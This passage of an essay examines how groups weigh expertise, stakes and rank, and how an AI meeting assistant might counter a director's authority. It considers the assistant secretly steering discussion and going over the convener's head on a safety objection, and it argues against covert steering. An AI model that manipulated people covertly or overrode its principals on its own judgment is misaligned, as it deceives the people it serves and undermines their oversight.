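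Asking the members to rate one another might not help. Barton and Bunderson (2014), in *Assessing member expertise in groups*, warn that such assessments can be wrong because people rely on quick but unreliable rules of thumb. Shapley and Grofman suggest using a person's record of past predictions where one exists, but a team that makes four releases a year would need a long time to build one.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, devised a quicker method that doesn't depend on reputation. An analyst asks experts test questions from their field to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5 percent of the time, below the middle value half the time and above the high value 5 percent of the time. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 questions, about one true answer should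 fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

Cooke's method scores how well an expert's answers fit this pattern and multiplies the result by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are. The product sets the expert's weight, but experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get none. Cooke and his colleagues have reported that these weights usually do better than equal ones. Critics, including the decision analyst Robert Clemen, have questioned how much of the advantage remains on questions not used to set the weights.

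In the product team, the questions might be about how often earlier components failed. Writing 20 of them for one meeting would be excessive, but it might be worthwhile for a firm that often makes similar decisions. A good score could also give the junior engineer a known record that raises his colleagues' expectations of him. Because a bad score could count against him in his performance review, the firm would have to decide beforehand who sees the scores.

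Even if each person's accuracy is measured perfectly, the formula can fail when people make the same mistakes. Suppose the senior engineer, the designer and the analyst all take their view from the director's opening remarks. The four then vote as a bloc that is right 60 percent of the time. Because the bloc always wins under majority rule, the team's accuracy falls from 79 to 60 percent. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating people whose judgments are linked as a single voter, which would give the whole bloc a weight of 0.41.

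For numerical estimates, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for how many independent judges a group is worth. With J judges and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the answer is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Four people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are only as informative as 1.6 independent judges. This is another reason to have people write down their views before the director speaks, because their errors are then more likely to be independent.

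### When people treat each other too equally

The Air Force sergeants deferred to a captain's rank when it had nothing to do with the task. People whose partners have no rank may make a different mistake. *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2015) reports that pairs gave each other's opinions nearly equal weight even when one partner was clearly better at the task.

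Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) describes the experiment. The researchers put 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China into pairs. In each of 256 rounds, both men watched two short displays, decided separately which one contained a faint target and said how confident they were. If they disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to make the final decision.

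The better partner was right in about 70 percent of disagreements, so he should have gone with the other man's answer about 30 percent of the time, but he did so more than 40 percent of the time. The weaker partner should have given way about 70 percent of the time but did so only about half the time. (These targets make sense only because the men could see each other's confidence. Someone who knew only the averages would do best by always following the better partner.) The bias persisted when the researchers showed the men their scores, paid them for correct answers or secretly made the task harder for the weaker partner.

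The senior researcher suggested that people may want to share responsibility for mistakes or avoid making a partner feel excluded. Both motives are familiar in offices. But the participants were all men judging flickering shapes in pairs, and evidence from three countries doesn't justify Medical Xpress's description of the bias as "a universal human trait."

The equality bias may also depend on whether people decide privately before they discuss. In *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, pairs who did so gave too much credit to the less reliable partner. When they skipped this step and went straight to discussion, the more reliable partner correctly dominated. This seems to count against having everyone write first, but neither partner had authority over the other, so the one who saw better could dominate. In the product meeting, immediate discussion would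 probably favor the director whether or not she was right. The team could keep the silent writing and then ask each person what their view is based on, which would show that one of the five opinions comes from a test.

### Power in proportion to stakes

The formula for expertise assumes everyone wants the same result. Members of the product team may agree that the component has a 4 percent chance of failing and still disagree about the release, because a failure would harm them in different ways.

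In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the decision affects how well their life goes, not only financially. Feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to give someone a stake. They argue that this principle explains many existing practices. Towns decide local matters because outsiders have little at stake, and individuals decide what to believe because nobody else has nearly as much at stake. Equal votes suit a national election because citizens' stakes are roughly equal.

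They support the principle in three ways. If people who barely care about an outcome can outvote those whose lives depend on it, equal votes don't show equal respect. People also have more control over their own lives when they have more say in what affects them most. The final argument is a theorem about voting. Let I(x) be how well a person does under option x. For a choice between x and y, give that person a weight of

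|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

where f is a function that can give extra priority to people who are badly off. If f is the square root, for instance, an improvement from 1 to 4 counts as much as one from 81 to 100. If everyone votes for whatever serves their own interests, the winning option is always the one with the higher total of f(I) across the group. The proof is short. Each weight is what that person gains or loses, so the side with more weight gains more than the other side loses.

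Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that someone who knows the weights may still need the vote, because we often know roughly how much a decision matters to a person without knowing which option they prefer. The director may know, for example, that the junior engineer will handle every repair, but not whether he would rather do that than explain a delay.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject extending the principle to expertise. An expert can judge whether a plan will work, but this gives them no special understanding of other people's interests and no right to represent them. Experts should gain influence by giving reasons that persuade the others, who then vote on their own judgment. They make an exception for groups whose members share the same interests and differ only in what they know. This exception fits the team's question about whether the component will fail.

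Stakes are hard to measure in practice because everyone has a reason to exaggerate their own. Giving people influence in proportion to their stakes can also favor the person who already has the most power. The director, for example, may have promised the date to a customer and may lose her job if it slips. Yet the people with the largest stake could be the absent customers, since a faulty part might burn them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want others to represent the interests of people who can't take part, such as future generations, and the team could likewise ask one member to speak for customers.

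Other philosophers accept that votes should sometimes be unequal but disagree about how to weight them. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of setting weights faces serious objections, and defend a criterion based on personal autonomy instead.

### Why knowing more may not entitle someone to more votes

In a book published in 1861, John Stuart Mill argued for both democracy and unequal votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought democracy led to better laws partly because it forced decision-makers to take more people's interests and opinions into account. But he also proposed giving educated people several votes and everyone else one. He was willing to use occupation as evidence, so an employer might get more votes than a foreman, and a foreman more than a laborer. In the product team, this would give the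 director extra votes because of her position.

The five votes in the next table show how much the choice of rule matters. The votes, stakes and extra votes for job titles are invented, and the expertise weights come from the earlier example.

| Member | Vote | Equal votes | Weight by expertise | Weight by stake | Votes by job title |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Release | 1 | 0.41 | 5 | 3 |
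| Senior engineer | Release | 1 | 0.41 | 2 | 2 |
| Designer | Release | 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Junior engineer | Delay | 1 | 2.20 | 3 | 1 |
| Analyst | Delay | 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Result | | Release, 3 to 2 | Delay, 2.6 to 1.2 | Release, 8 to 4 | Release, 6 to 2 |

Only weighting by expertise delays the release. If someone also voted on behalf of customers with a stake of 10, weighting by stake would delay it too, by 14 to 8. An assistant that chose the weights would therefore often decide the result.

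The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know more than others, but he objects to plans like Mill's. He argues that expertise alone doesn't entitle someone to be in charge, because authority over others needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people can disagree about who is wise. He adds that an educated group may have biases that cancel out the benefits of its education. For example, senior staff may know more about releases than junior staff, but they may also be the ones whose bonuses depend on the release date.

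Thomas Christiano argues for equal votes because they treat people as equals in a way that everyone can see. People disagree about justice and tend to judge it from their own position. If some get extra votes because others consider them wiser, everyone else has reason to think that the system treats their interests as less important. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that when people have unequal stakes, equal power doesn't give their interests equal consideration, because each vote counts the same however much the voter has at stake.

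These arguments are mostly about states. *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, for example, argues that fairness requires an equal distribution of power in politics. A firm has a narrower purpose than a state, and employees can leave, although Brighouse and Fleurbaey call it naive to justify authoritarian management on that ground when quitting is so costly. I doubt Christiano's argument shows that a release needs five equal votes, but it supports a weaker rule, that anyone whose judgment counts for less should be able to see why. The analyst can check a reason like "you haven't seen the test results", but not "you're too junior to understand".

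Miranda Fricker's work on discounted testimony also supports giving speakers the credibility they deserve rather than equal weight. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher describes cases where prejudice about a speaker's identity leads listeners to believe them less than they should. This wrongs the speaker as someone who knows things and deprives listeners of the information. Kellogg Insight's *When What You Know Is Not Enough* describes a similar pattern in research by Katherine Phillips and Melissa Thomas-Hunt, where expectations about gender interfered with how people expressed, recognized and used expertise.

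The remedy for this injustice is to give people the credibility the evidence supports. If the team treats the junior engineer as a 0.6 when he is a 0.9, equal weight would still undervalue him. Fricker's main concern is prejudice about identities such as race and gender. A team that ignores him only because of his job title may not commit exactly the wrong she describes, but it still loses his information.

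### Who sounds reasonable

If expertise should work through persuasion, people need a fair chance to persuade. Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young doubted that ordinary discussion gives them one. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), Sanders argued that people who discuss politics tend to reward calm, general and well-organized arguments, which the already privileged have had the most practice making. Others may get little attention even when they have good reasons. She suggested giving more room to testimony, in which people tell their own story in their own way without having to argue for the common good.

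Young made a related argument in 1996. She thought that norms of debate favored assertive, formal and unemotional speech, and that these norms belonged to particular groups and institutions. She wanted discussion to include greeting, rhetoric and storytelling as well as argument.

A senior engineer who has presented to executives for ten years may make a weak case for a release sound better than a junior engineer's strong case against it. This challenges Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view that the ability to give reasons is a legitimate source of influence. An assistant that summarizes the discussion could add to the senior engineer's advantage, because "the schedule has adequate margin" looks like an argument, while "the casing made a noise I didn't like" is easy to leave out.

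Some standards of argument are more than habits of the privileged, though. The team should trust a repeated cold test more than an odd noise, however either is expressed, but the noise could be a reason to run the test. An assistant can help by keeping the engineer's observation in his own words and asking him to describe what he noticed rather than to make a case.

### How the voting rule changes who speaks

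The weights described so far apply after the discussion, but they also influence the discussion itself, because people consider how the group will decide when they choose whether to speak.

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, ran an experiment with 470 people in 94 groups of five. Each group discussed how to divide money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling errors. The researchers randomly varied the number of women in the group and whether it had to decide by majority or unanimous vote. They recorded each person on a separate audio track and measured their share of the talking, which would be 20 percent if all five spoke equally.

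| Women in the group | Decision rule | Average share for each man (%) | Average share for each woman (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority | 21.8 | 13.0 |
| 1 | Unanimous | 20.5 | 17.9 |
| 4 | Majority | 18.3 | 20.4 |
| 4 | Unanimous | 28.9 | 17.8 |

A lone woman spoke much less than the men under majority rule, but under unanimous rule the gap was small and not statistically significant. Karpowitz and colleagues think a unanimous rule makes people feel they should include everyone, since every vote is needed. But the unanimous rule also helped outnumbered men. A man with four women did almost 29 percent of the talking under that rule.

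After the discussion, each person privately named the most influential member, and people who had spoken more received more votes. When women were outnumbered, a woman came first or tied for first in 25 percent of the groups with a unanimous rule and 13 percent of those with majority rule. No lone woman came first under majority rule. The researchers estimate that differences in speaking time account for 59 percent of the combined effect of the rule and the number of women on the gap in influence. That estimate is less certain than the effects of the rule, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how much people spoke.

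Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant's *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, a later analysis of the experiment, found a similar pattern in interruptions. When women were outnumbered under majority rule, they received more negative interruptions than positive ones while speaking, and then lost influence in both their own view and that of others. Positive interruptions outnumbered negative ones when the group had to be unanimous or included many women.

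Each combination had only six to ten groups, and one result didn't fit the theory. Even under majority rule, women spoke less than men in groups where they outnumbered the men three to two. All the participants were non-Hispanic white Americans, and most groups were strangers to one another. None of the groups had a boss, so the experiment can't show what a unanimous rule would do for a junior employee.

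In the product meeting, a unanimous rule would require the other four to answer the junior engineer before they could release the product. But the director is also alone in her position, and she might use the rule as the outnumbered men did, to talk even more. She would also have a veto, and the junior engineer would have to be willing to block her plan. If she gave her real reason for wanting unanimity, which might be to share the blame for a recall, he could reasonably prefer that she decide alone.

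A narrower unanimous rule might work better. Before the director decides, all five could privately confirm that they know of no failed test that the team hasn't discussed. If anyone couldn't confirm this, the team would reopen its discussion of the component, but she would still decide about Friday. The junior engineer could then no longer just stay quiet, and would have to either report the cold test or give a false answer. Because that is a harder position, the team should agree to the rule before anyone has a failed test to report.

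## May an assistant counter rank when the convener has not agreed?

A rule that everyone must disclose failed tests needs the director's agreement. She might refuse, perhaps because she thinks the meeting is too short or just wants her target date. The assistant could then take one of three positions.

Under deference, the assistant follows the convener's instructions on how to run the meeting, even if the discussion suffers. Under service to the group, it works for everyone present and may help a junior member against the convener's wishes. Under conditional authority, it may equalize voices only by rules it has announced, which must apply to everyone and be accepted by the convener or the group.

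### The best case for each position

The director, not the assistant, will have to answer for a late release or a recall. She also knows things the assistant doesn't, perhaps that the team spent two hours on this component last week or that the junior engineer has asked her not to put him on the spot. If the assistant overrides her on a guess, she can't hold it responsible for the result, but she can remove it, and the team would then lose the modest help she was willing to accept. Deference also has an advantage when thousands of firms use the same assistant, because a mistaken idea about when to override a boss would affect all of them at once.

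One argument for serving the group is that the director already has a lot of power. She sets the agenda, makes the decision and writes the performance reviews. If the assistant obeys only her, she also controls the summary and whom it invites to speak. The other four have to accept an assistant that records their words, though they didn't choose it. Helping them may also be better for the firm. It presumably wants to know about a faulty component, even if a director with a bonus at stake doesn't.

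Conditional authority lets the assistant help without judging who is being silenced. If the rule is that everyone gets a minute to name a risk, the director knows what to expect and the junior engineer knows he will get a turn. Either can complain if the assistant breaks the rule. But a director who dislikes a rule can refuse it, so the teams that most need one may be the least likely to get it.

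The answer also depends on whose acceptance counts. If the other four want a round and the director doesn't, a majority of the group has accepted it, but she can still switch the assistant off. A vote in front of her would be a poor guide to what they want. But the director has a boss too, and the firm could adopt the rule for all its release meetings, which would bind her without her agreement.

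### Do teams work better with more hierarchy?

Strong hierarchies do not generally seem to help teams, which makes deference harder to defend. *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies of 13,914 teams and found that more hierarchical teams performed slightly worse (estimated correlation ρ = −0.08) and were slightly less viable (ρ = −0.11). Lower viability means roughly that members were less able or willing to keep working together.

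These effects are very small. Suppose one team is a standard deviation above average in hierarchy and another is a standard deviation below. If hierarchy and performance are roughly normally distributed, the more hierarchical team would perform worse about 55 times in 100. It is also uncertain whether hierarchy causes the worse performance, because a struggling team may get a stricter boss.

Greer and colleagues found no overall support for the usual argument for hierarchy, which is that it helps people coordinate. They found that hierarchical teams were more prone to conflict, which helped explain why they did worse. The harm was greater when members had different skills and when positions in the hierarchy could change. They first reported the same for teams with unstable membership, but a later correction withdrew support for that result. Hierarchy was more helpful when the task was ambiguous.

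The product team's mix of two engineers, a designer and an analyst counts against a steep hierarchy, though the difficulty of weighing a customer's deadline against one failed test is a reason to have one. The finding about changeable positions also suggests that an assistant built to counter rank could add to the conflict if it makes the director's position look contestable without changing who decides. That is only a guess, because the meta-analysis compares teams with more and less hierarchy, so it can't show what happens when a team relaxes its hierarchy for a ten-minute discussion and then lets the boss decide.

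### How far does a manager's authority reach?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government*, her 2015 Tanner lectures, that even if hierarchy is useful, a manager may not be entitled to obedience on everything. She describes a government as any arrangement in which some people can give others orders and punish disobedience. A government is private when the people under it have no say in how it works and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. By this definition, most American workplaces are private governments. Under the usual American rule, an employer can fire someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, including many things the person does outside work.

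Anderson accepts much of the economic case for managers. A firm can't write a contract that covers every task in advance, so someone needs open-ended authority to redirect people when plans change. But she argues that this doesn't explain why an employer's power should extend to an employee's politics or Facebook posts. The same distinction applies in a meeting. The director needs the authority to end a discussion and set a date, or the team might never release anything. It is much harder to see why she needs to know who privately criticized her plan.

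The economist Tyler Cowen (2015), in *Tanner lecture comment*, replied that Anderson pays too little attention to what employers' discretion achieves. Employees can misbehave in many ways that a firm can't define in a contract or prove in court. A firing that looks arbitrary may protect other workers, for instance from a colleague who posts racist comments. Firms also compete for talented people, which gives them a reason to be tolerant. Cowen admits that discretion leads to abuses but thinks they are relatively few and outweighed by the benefits to workers and customers. He gives no count of the abuses, although he criticizes Anderson for the same omission.

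Cowen also worries less about employers' power when workers can leave easily. This is a reasonable point about the junior engineer's career, since he has less to fear if he can find a similar job within a month. But his departure wouldn't fix the component, and the team would lose the person who ran the test.

They also disagree about giving workers a formal voice. Anderson mentions the German system, in which employees have seats on company boards. Cowen cites a 2002 study by Gorton and Schmid, which estimated that this system lowers shareholder value by about 26 percent. More recent work by Jäger, Schoefer and Heining examined a weaker version, in which workers get a third of the seats. It found that investment increased, with no clear effect on profitability. So giving employees some power over a firm doesn't necessarily make it less efficient, although a board seat is very different from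 a turn in a meeting.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’* lists other objections to Anderson, including that workers consent to unequal relationships and that employers could make the terms clear at the start. Clear terms would help with a group assistant, because new employees who are told that the director can read whatever they write to it can at least avoid confiding in it. But the terms can still be bad even if they are clear, and people who need the job may accept them anyway.

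Another complaint applies even when bosses behave well. *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* suggests that workers object to being bossed because they have "claims against inferiority", or claims not to be placed beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Even a considerate director could therefore owe her team something. An assistant that gives everyone a turn might reduce this inferiority but wouldn't end it, because she would still be in charge. If an IT manager secretly set the assistant to overrule her, the manager would become another person with power that nobody could question.

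### How airlines taught junior pilots to challenge captains

Commercial aviation has authorized people to speak against rank for decades. In December 1978, a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, while he dealt with a landing-gear problem. His crew mentioned the falling fuel level, but not forcefully enough to make him land. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. US accident investigators blamed the captain for not responding properly, and said the other two crew members had either not grasped the danger or not communicated it to him. They recommended assertiveness training for junior crew and participative management training for captains.

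NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United began a training program in 1981. This kind of training, which airlines now call crew resource management, covers workload and decision-making as well as speaking up. Instructors often teach juniors to get the captain's attention, state a concern, describe the problem, propose a solution and ask for agreement. A first officer might say, "Captain, I'm worried about fuel. We have 15 minutes left. I think we should land now. Do you agree?" Some airlines also have a two-challenge rule, under which the other pilot takes control if the flying pilot doesn't respond properly to two challenges.

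Crews study accidents in a classroom and then fly a whole simulated trip in which something goes wrong. Afterwards, they go over what they said and did. Captains also learn to tell their crew before a flight that they want to hear about problems. Pilots repeat the training throughout their careers.

Its effect on behavior is better established than its effect on accidents. In 2001, Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of such training and found that people generally liked it, learned from it and often behaved differently afterwards. They couldn't establish whether it made flying safer, because airline accidents are rare and aircraft and procedures were improving at the same time.

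Airlines have spent decades training and encouraging crews to speak up, but permission to speak has not been enough to end silence. In 2012, Bienefeld and Grote surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline, who reported speaking up in only about half of the situations where they thought it was necessary.

Some of the best evidence on outcomes comes from surgery. In 2010, Neily and colleagues compared 74 US veterans' hospitals that had introduced similar team training with 34 that hadn't yet. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18 percent in the first group and 7 percent in the second. The hospitals weren't randomly assigned, and the program also included briefings and checklists, so speaking up may account for only part of the difference.

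The captain still makes the final decision in this system, which is consistent with deference. But a captain can't cancel the first officer's duty to speak, because the airline set that rule for both of them. This is the clearest precedent for countering rank without the consent of the person in charge. The firm could likewise require the junior engineer to report a failed test and the director to answer him.

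If a plane is about to fly into a hillside, a cockpit warning system plays the words "Pull up", even when the captain is at the controls, and pilots train to respond at once. The system has a narrow purpose and uses measurements such as height and rate of descent. A group assistant should have less authority because it usually has to interpret what people mean. The director also has less at stake than a captain, who would be in the crash too.

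### What people in male-dominated teams hope for and fear

In *Beyond a Neutral Tool or Teammate*, Duan, Freeman and McNeese (2026) asked 30 AI professionals, 22 of them women, how an AI system might help women in teams made up mostly of men. The interviewees were imagining systems rather than reviewing ones they had used, so their answers show what people might accept but not whether it would work.

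Many wanted a record that others couldn't easily dismiss. One woman suggested that an AI could show who had first proposed an idea that the group later credited to someone else. Others wanted counts of interruptions, or discreet messages telling the team's leader whom to bring in. One man imagined smart glasses that would privately remind a woman that she hadn't spoken yet.

They also worried about surveillance. One woman feared the system could become "like Big Brother". A man who was mostly comfortable with monitoring said that everyone should consent and that nobody should use speaking times to rank people's performance. Some had doubts about giving the AI a female voice or character, because it could reinforce stereotypes. A researcher had seen male participants in her own experiments make sexist jokes about a female-coded agent.

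They disagreed about when the AI should intervene. A public correction could embarrass both the person who interrupted and the person the AI was trying to protect. But one woman said that if help came only after the meeting, her male colleagues would still see her as someone without opinions. Another doubted that the men would learn from a report afterwards, since men capable of such reflection wouldn't interrupt in the first place.

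Duan and colleagues suggest that the system respond in steps, which the team would agree on in advance. It could first send a private message to the person causing the problem or to the facilitator, then give the group an unobtrusive signal if the problem continued. The researchers also want such tools to ask dominant members to adapt, so that women don't have to do all the adjusting. The stepped response is close to conditional authority, but it depends on the system detecting serious problems.

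The study is about gender, not formal rank, although the interviewees also described exclusion based on seniority. Sixteen of the 22 women worked in academic research, while all seven men worked in industry, so differences between the women's and men's answers may partly reflect where they worked. Messaging the team's leader is also a poor remedy when the leader is talking too much.

### Five instructions from the director

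The three positions often agree about the product meeting, and their disagreements are narrower than the general arguments suggest.

| The director's wish | Deference | Service to the group | Conditional authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the discussion brief | Comply | Comply, but tell her if she is using most of the time | Apply the limit to everyone, including her |
| Skip the junior engineer | Comply | Offer him a turn anyway | Cancel the round for everyone or announce the exception |
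| Find out who objected in private | Tell her, unless it promised confidentiality | Refuse | Follow the privacy rule it announced |
| Leave the objection out of the minutes | Leave it out, but don't claim that nobody objected | Include it | Record everyone's reasons or nobody's |
| Go ahead despite a safety objection | Warn her, then accept her decision | Make sure the whole team knows | Use the reporting route the firm has set up |

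**The director asks for brevity.** All three positions let the assistant comply, because a short meeting is a legitimate aim and a time limit need not favor anyone. They differ over whether the limit applies to her. If everyone gets one minute and she talks for ten, a deferential assistant would treat her as exempt. Under conditional authority, she would have to claim the exemption openly. The exemption may be reasonable, since she might need ten minutes to explain the customer's contract.

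**She asks the assistant to skip the junior engineer.** She could have a kind reason, such as a request from him. A deferential assistant would assume so and leave him out. An assistant that serves the group would ask him privately whether he wants a turn. Under conditional authority, she could cancel the round for everyone, but not secretly remove one person from a round the assistant had described as open to all. Even a deferential assistant wouldn't be allowed to tell the team that everyone had had a turn, or to stop him from speaking if he asked.

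**She asks who objected in private.** Whether the assistant should tell her depends mostly on what it told people before they wrote to it. If it promised confidentiality, all three positions should lead it to refuse, since deference to the director doesn't require deceiving her staff. If it said nothing about privacy, deference would allow it to name the engineer, but service to the group would not. The safest course is to state the rule before anyone writes. As with questions about who wrote a post, the assistant should give the same refusal whether or not it has received an objection. It should promise only as much privacy as the software provides, because the director may be able to read the stored messages herself.

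**She asks for minutes that omit the objection.** Minutes can leave out a discussion without being misleading. Under *Robert's Rules*, they mainly record what a meeting did, not what members said. A one-line record of the decision to release on Friday would therefore be acceptable under all three positions. Minutes that list the arguments for Friday but omit the one against it are a problem. A deferential assistant might still write them if it didn't state or imply that everyone agreed, but it is hard to write one-sided minutes without implying that. Under conditional authority, the team would choose one format for all its meetings, and any member could add a correction. This would also protect the director, because if the component later fails, she may want proof that the team considered the risk.

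**The objection concerns safety.** Suppose the component could burn a customer. Even a deferential assistant should make sure the director knows, because she can't take responsibility for a danger she hasn't heard about. One man whom Duan and colleagues interviewed described a female quality engineer whose urgent safety concern was dismissed in a meeting. She raised it again one-on-one, and it turned out to be valid. So a quick "noted" from the director is weak evidence that she has understood.

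If she understands the danger and still wants to release, the positions call for different actions. Under deference, the assistant would leave the decision with her. Under service to the group, it would tell the others, who may have a professional duty to act. Under conditional authority, it would send the failed test to the firm's safety officer if the firm had announced that every failed test goes there. I would choose conditional authority, because who hears about a burn risk shouldn't depend on a director's bonus.

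If the engineer mentioned the danger only in private, the assistant should have warned him beforehand, as human ombuds do, that its promise of confidentiality has an exception for serious harm. It should normally ask him to report the test himself before it uses that exception. None of this justifies contacting customers or journalists on its own initiative, because it has only one person's account of one cold test and may have misunderstood him.

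### Retaliation, hidden steering and the assistant's mistakes

If the assistant challenges the director, the junior engineer may suffer for it. Anderson points out that managers can punish people without firing them, for instance by giving them inconvenient hours or unpleasant work. The assistant probably wouldn't notice if the engineer's next three assignments were dull, and he would struggle to prove why he got them. The assistant should therefore get his permission before it raises anything that others could trace to him, apart from the safety exception he knew about.

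Legal protection covers only some cases. In the United States, a 2008 consumer-safety law protects manufacturers' employees who report, to their employer or the government, what they reasonably believe are violations of product-safety rules. It wouldn't help someone who had only called the release date unrealistic. A rule that all five people must name a risk would give that person some protection too. The director could still retaliate against the process by deciding with the senior engineer over lunch and using the meeting to announce the decision.

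An assistant could try to avoid her reaction by helping the junior engineer secretly. It might wait a little longer after he speaks, put his point last in the summary so that people remember it, or ask the director harder questions. Each could work because nobody would notice. The robot that ignored senior doctors in the Japanese experiment came close to this, since the doctors didn't know how it would behave. Milder concealment can also seem sensible. One of the men in the study by Duan and colleagues said he would introduce such a tool as a way to track system performance rather than as a fix for gender inequality.

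Deference and conditional authority both clearly rule out secret help. Service to the group also weighs against it, though it might seem to permit it, because the other members couldn't object to steering they didn't know about, and next time it might go against them. If the director found out, she would also have good reason to distrust every summary the assistant had written, including the accurate ones. A useful test is whether the assistant could announce what it was doing without spoiling the effect, as it easily could when asking each member to speak in turn.

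The assistant will also make honest mistakes. Yang and colleagues note that more users and longer conversations give a model more chances to confuse who said what. In their scheduling tests, some models settled on a decision too early. In the product meeting, the assistant might credit the designer with the engineer's objection, or record an agreement while he is still preparing to disagree.

Errors are especially likely if the assistant tries to detect who is being silenced. Suppose, for illustration, that someone holds back an important objection in 10 of every 100 meetings, and that the assistant judges 80 percent of meetings correctly, whether or not someone is holding back. It would correctly flag 8 of those 10 meetings but wrongly flag 18 of the other 90, so only 8 of its 26 interventions, or about 31 percent, would be justified. The same problem arises whenever the thing to be detected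 is uncommon. A director would stop listening to the assistant if about two in three of its accusations that she was silencing her team were wrong.

Asking everyone in turn doesn't require this kind of detection. It takes about five minutes in every meeting, including the many in which nobody has an objection, which is probably reasonable for a release decision but too long for a daily check-in. When the assistant relies on its own judgment, people should be able to see what it did and correct it. For example, it could show all five members the draft minutes before filing them. The director should be able to stop the assistant at any time, but the others should be able to see that she has.
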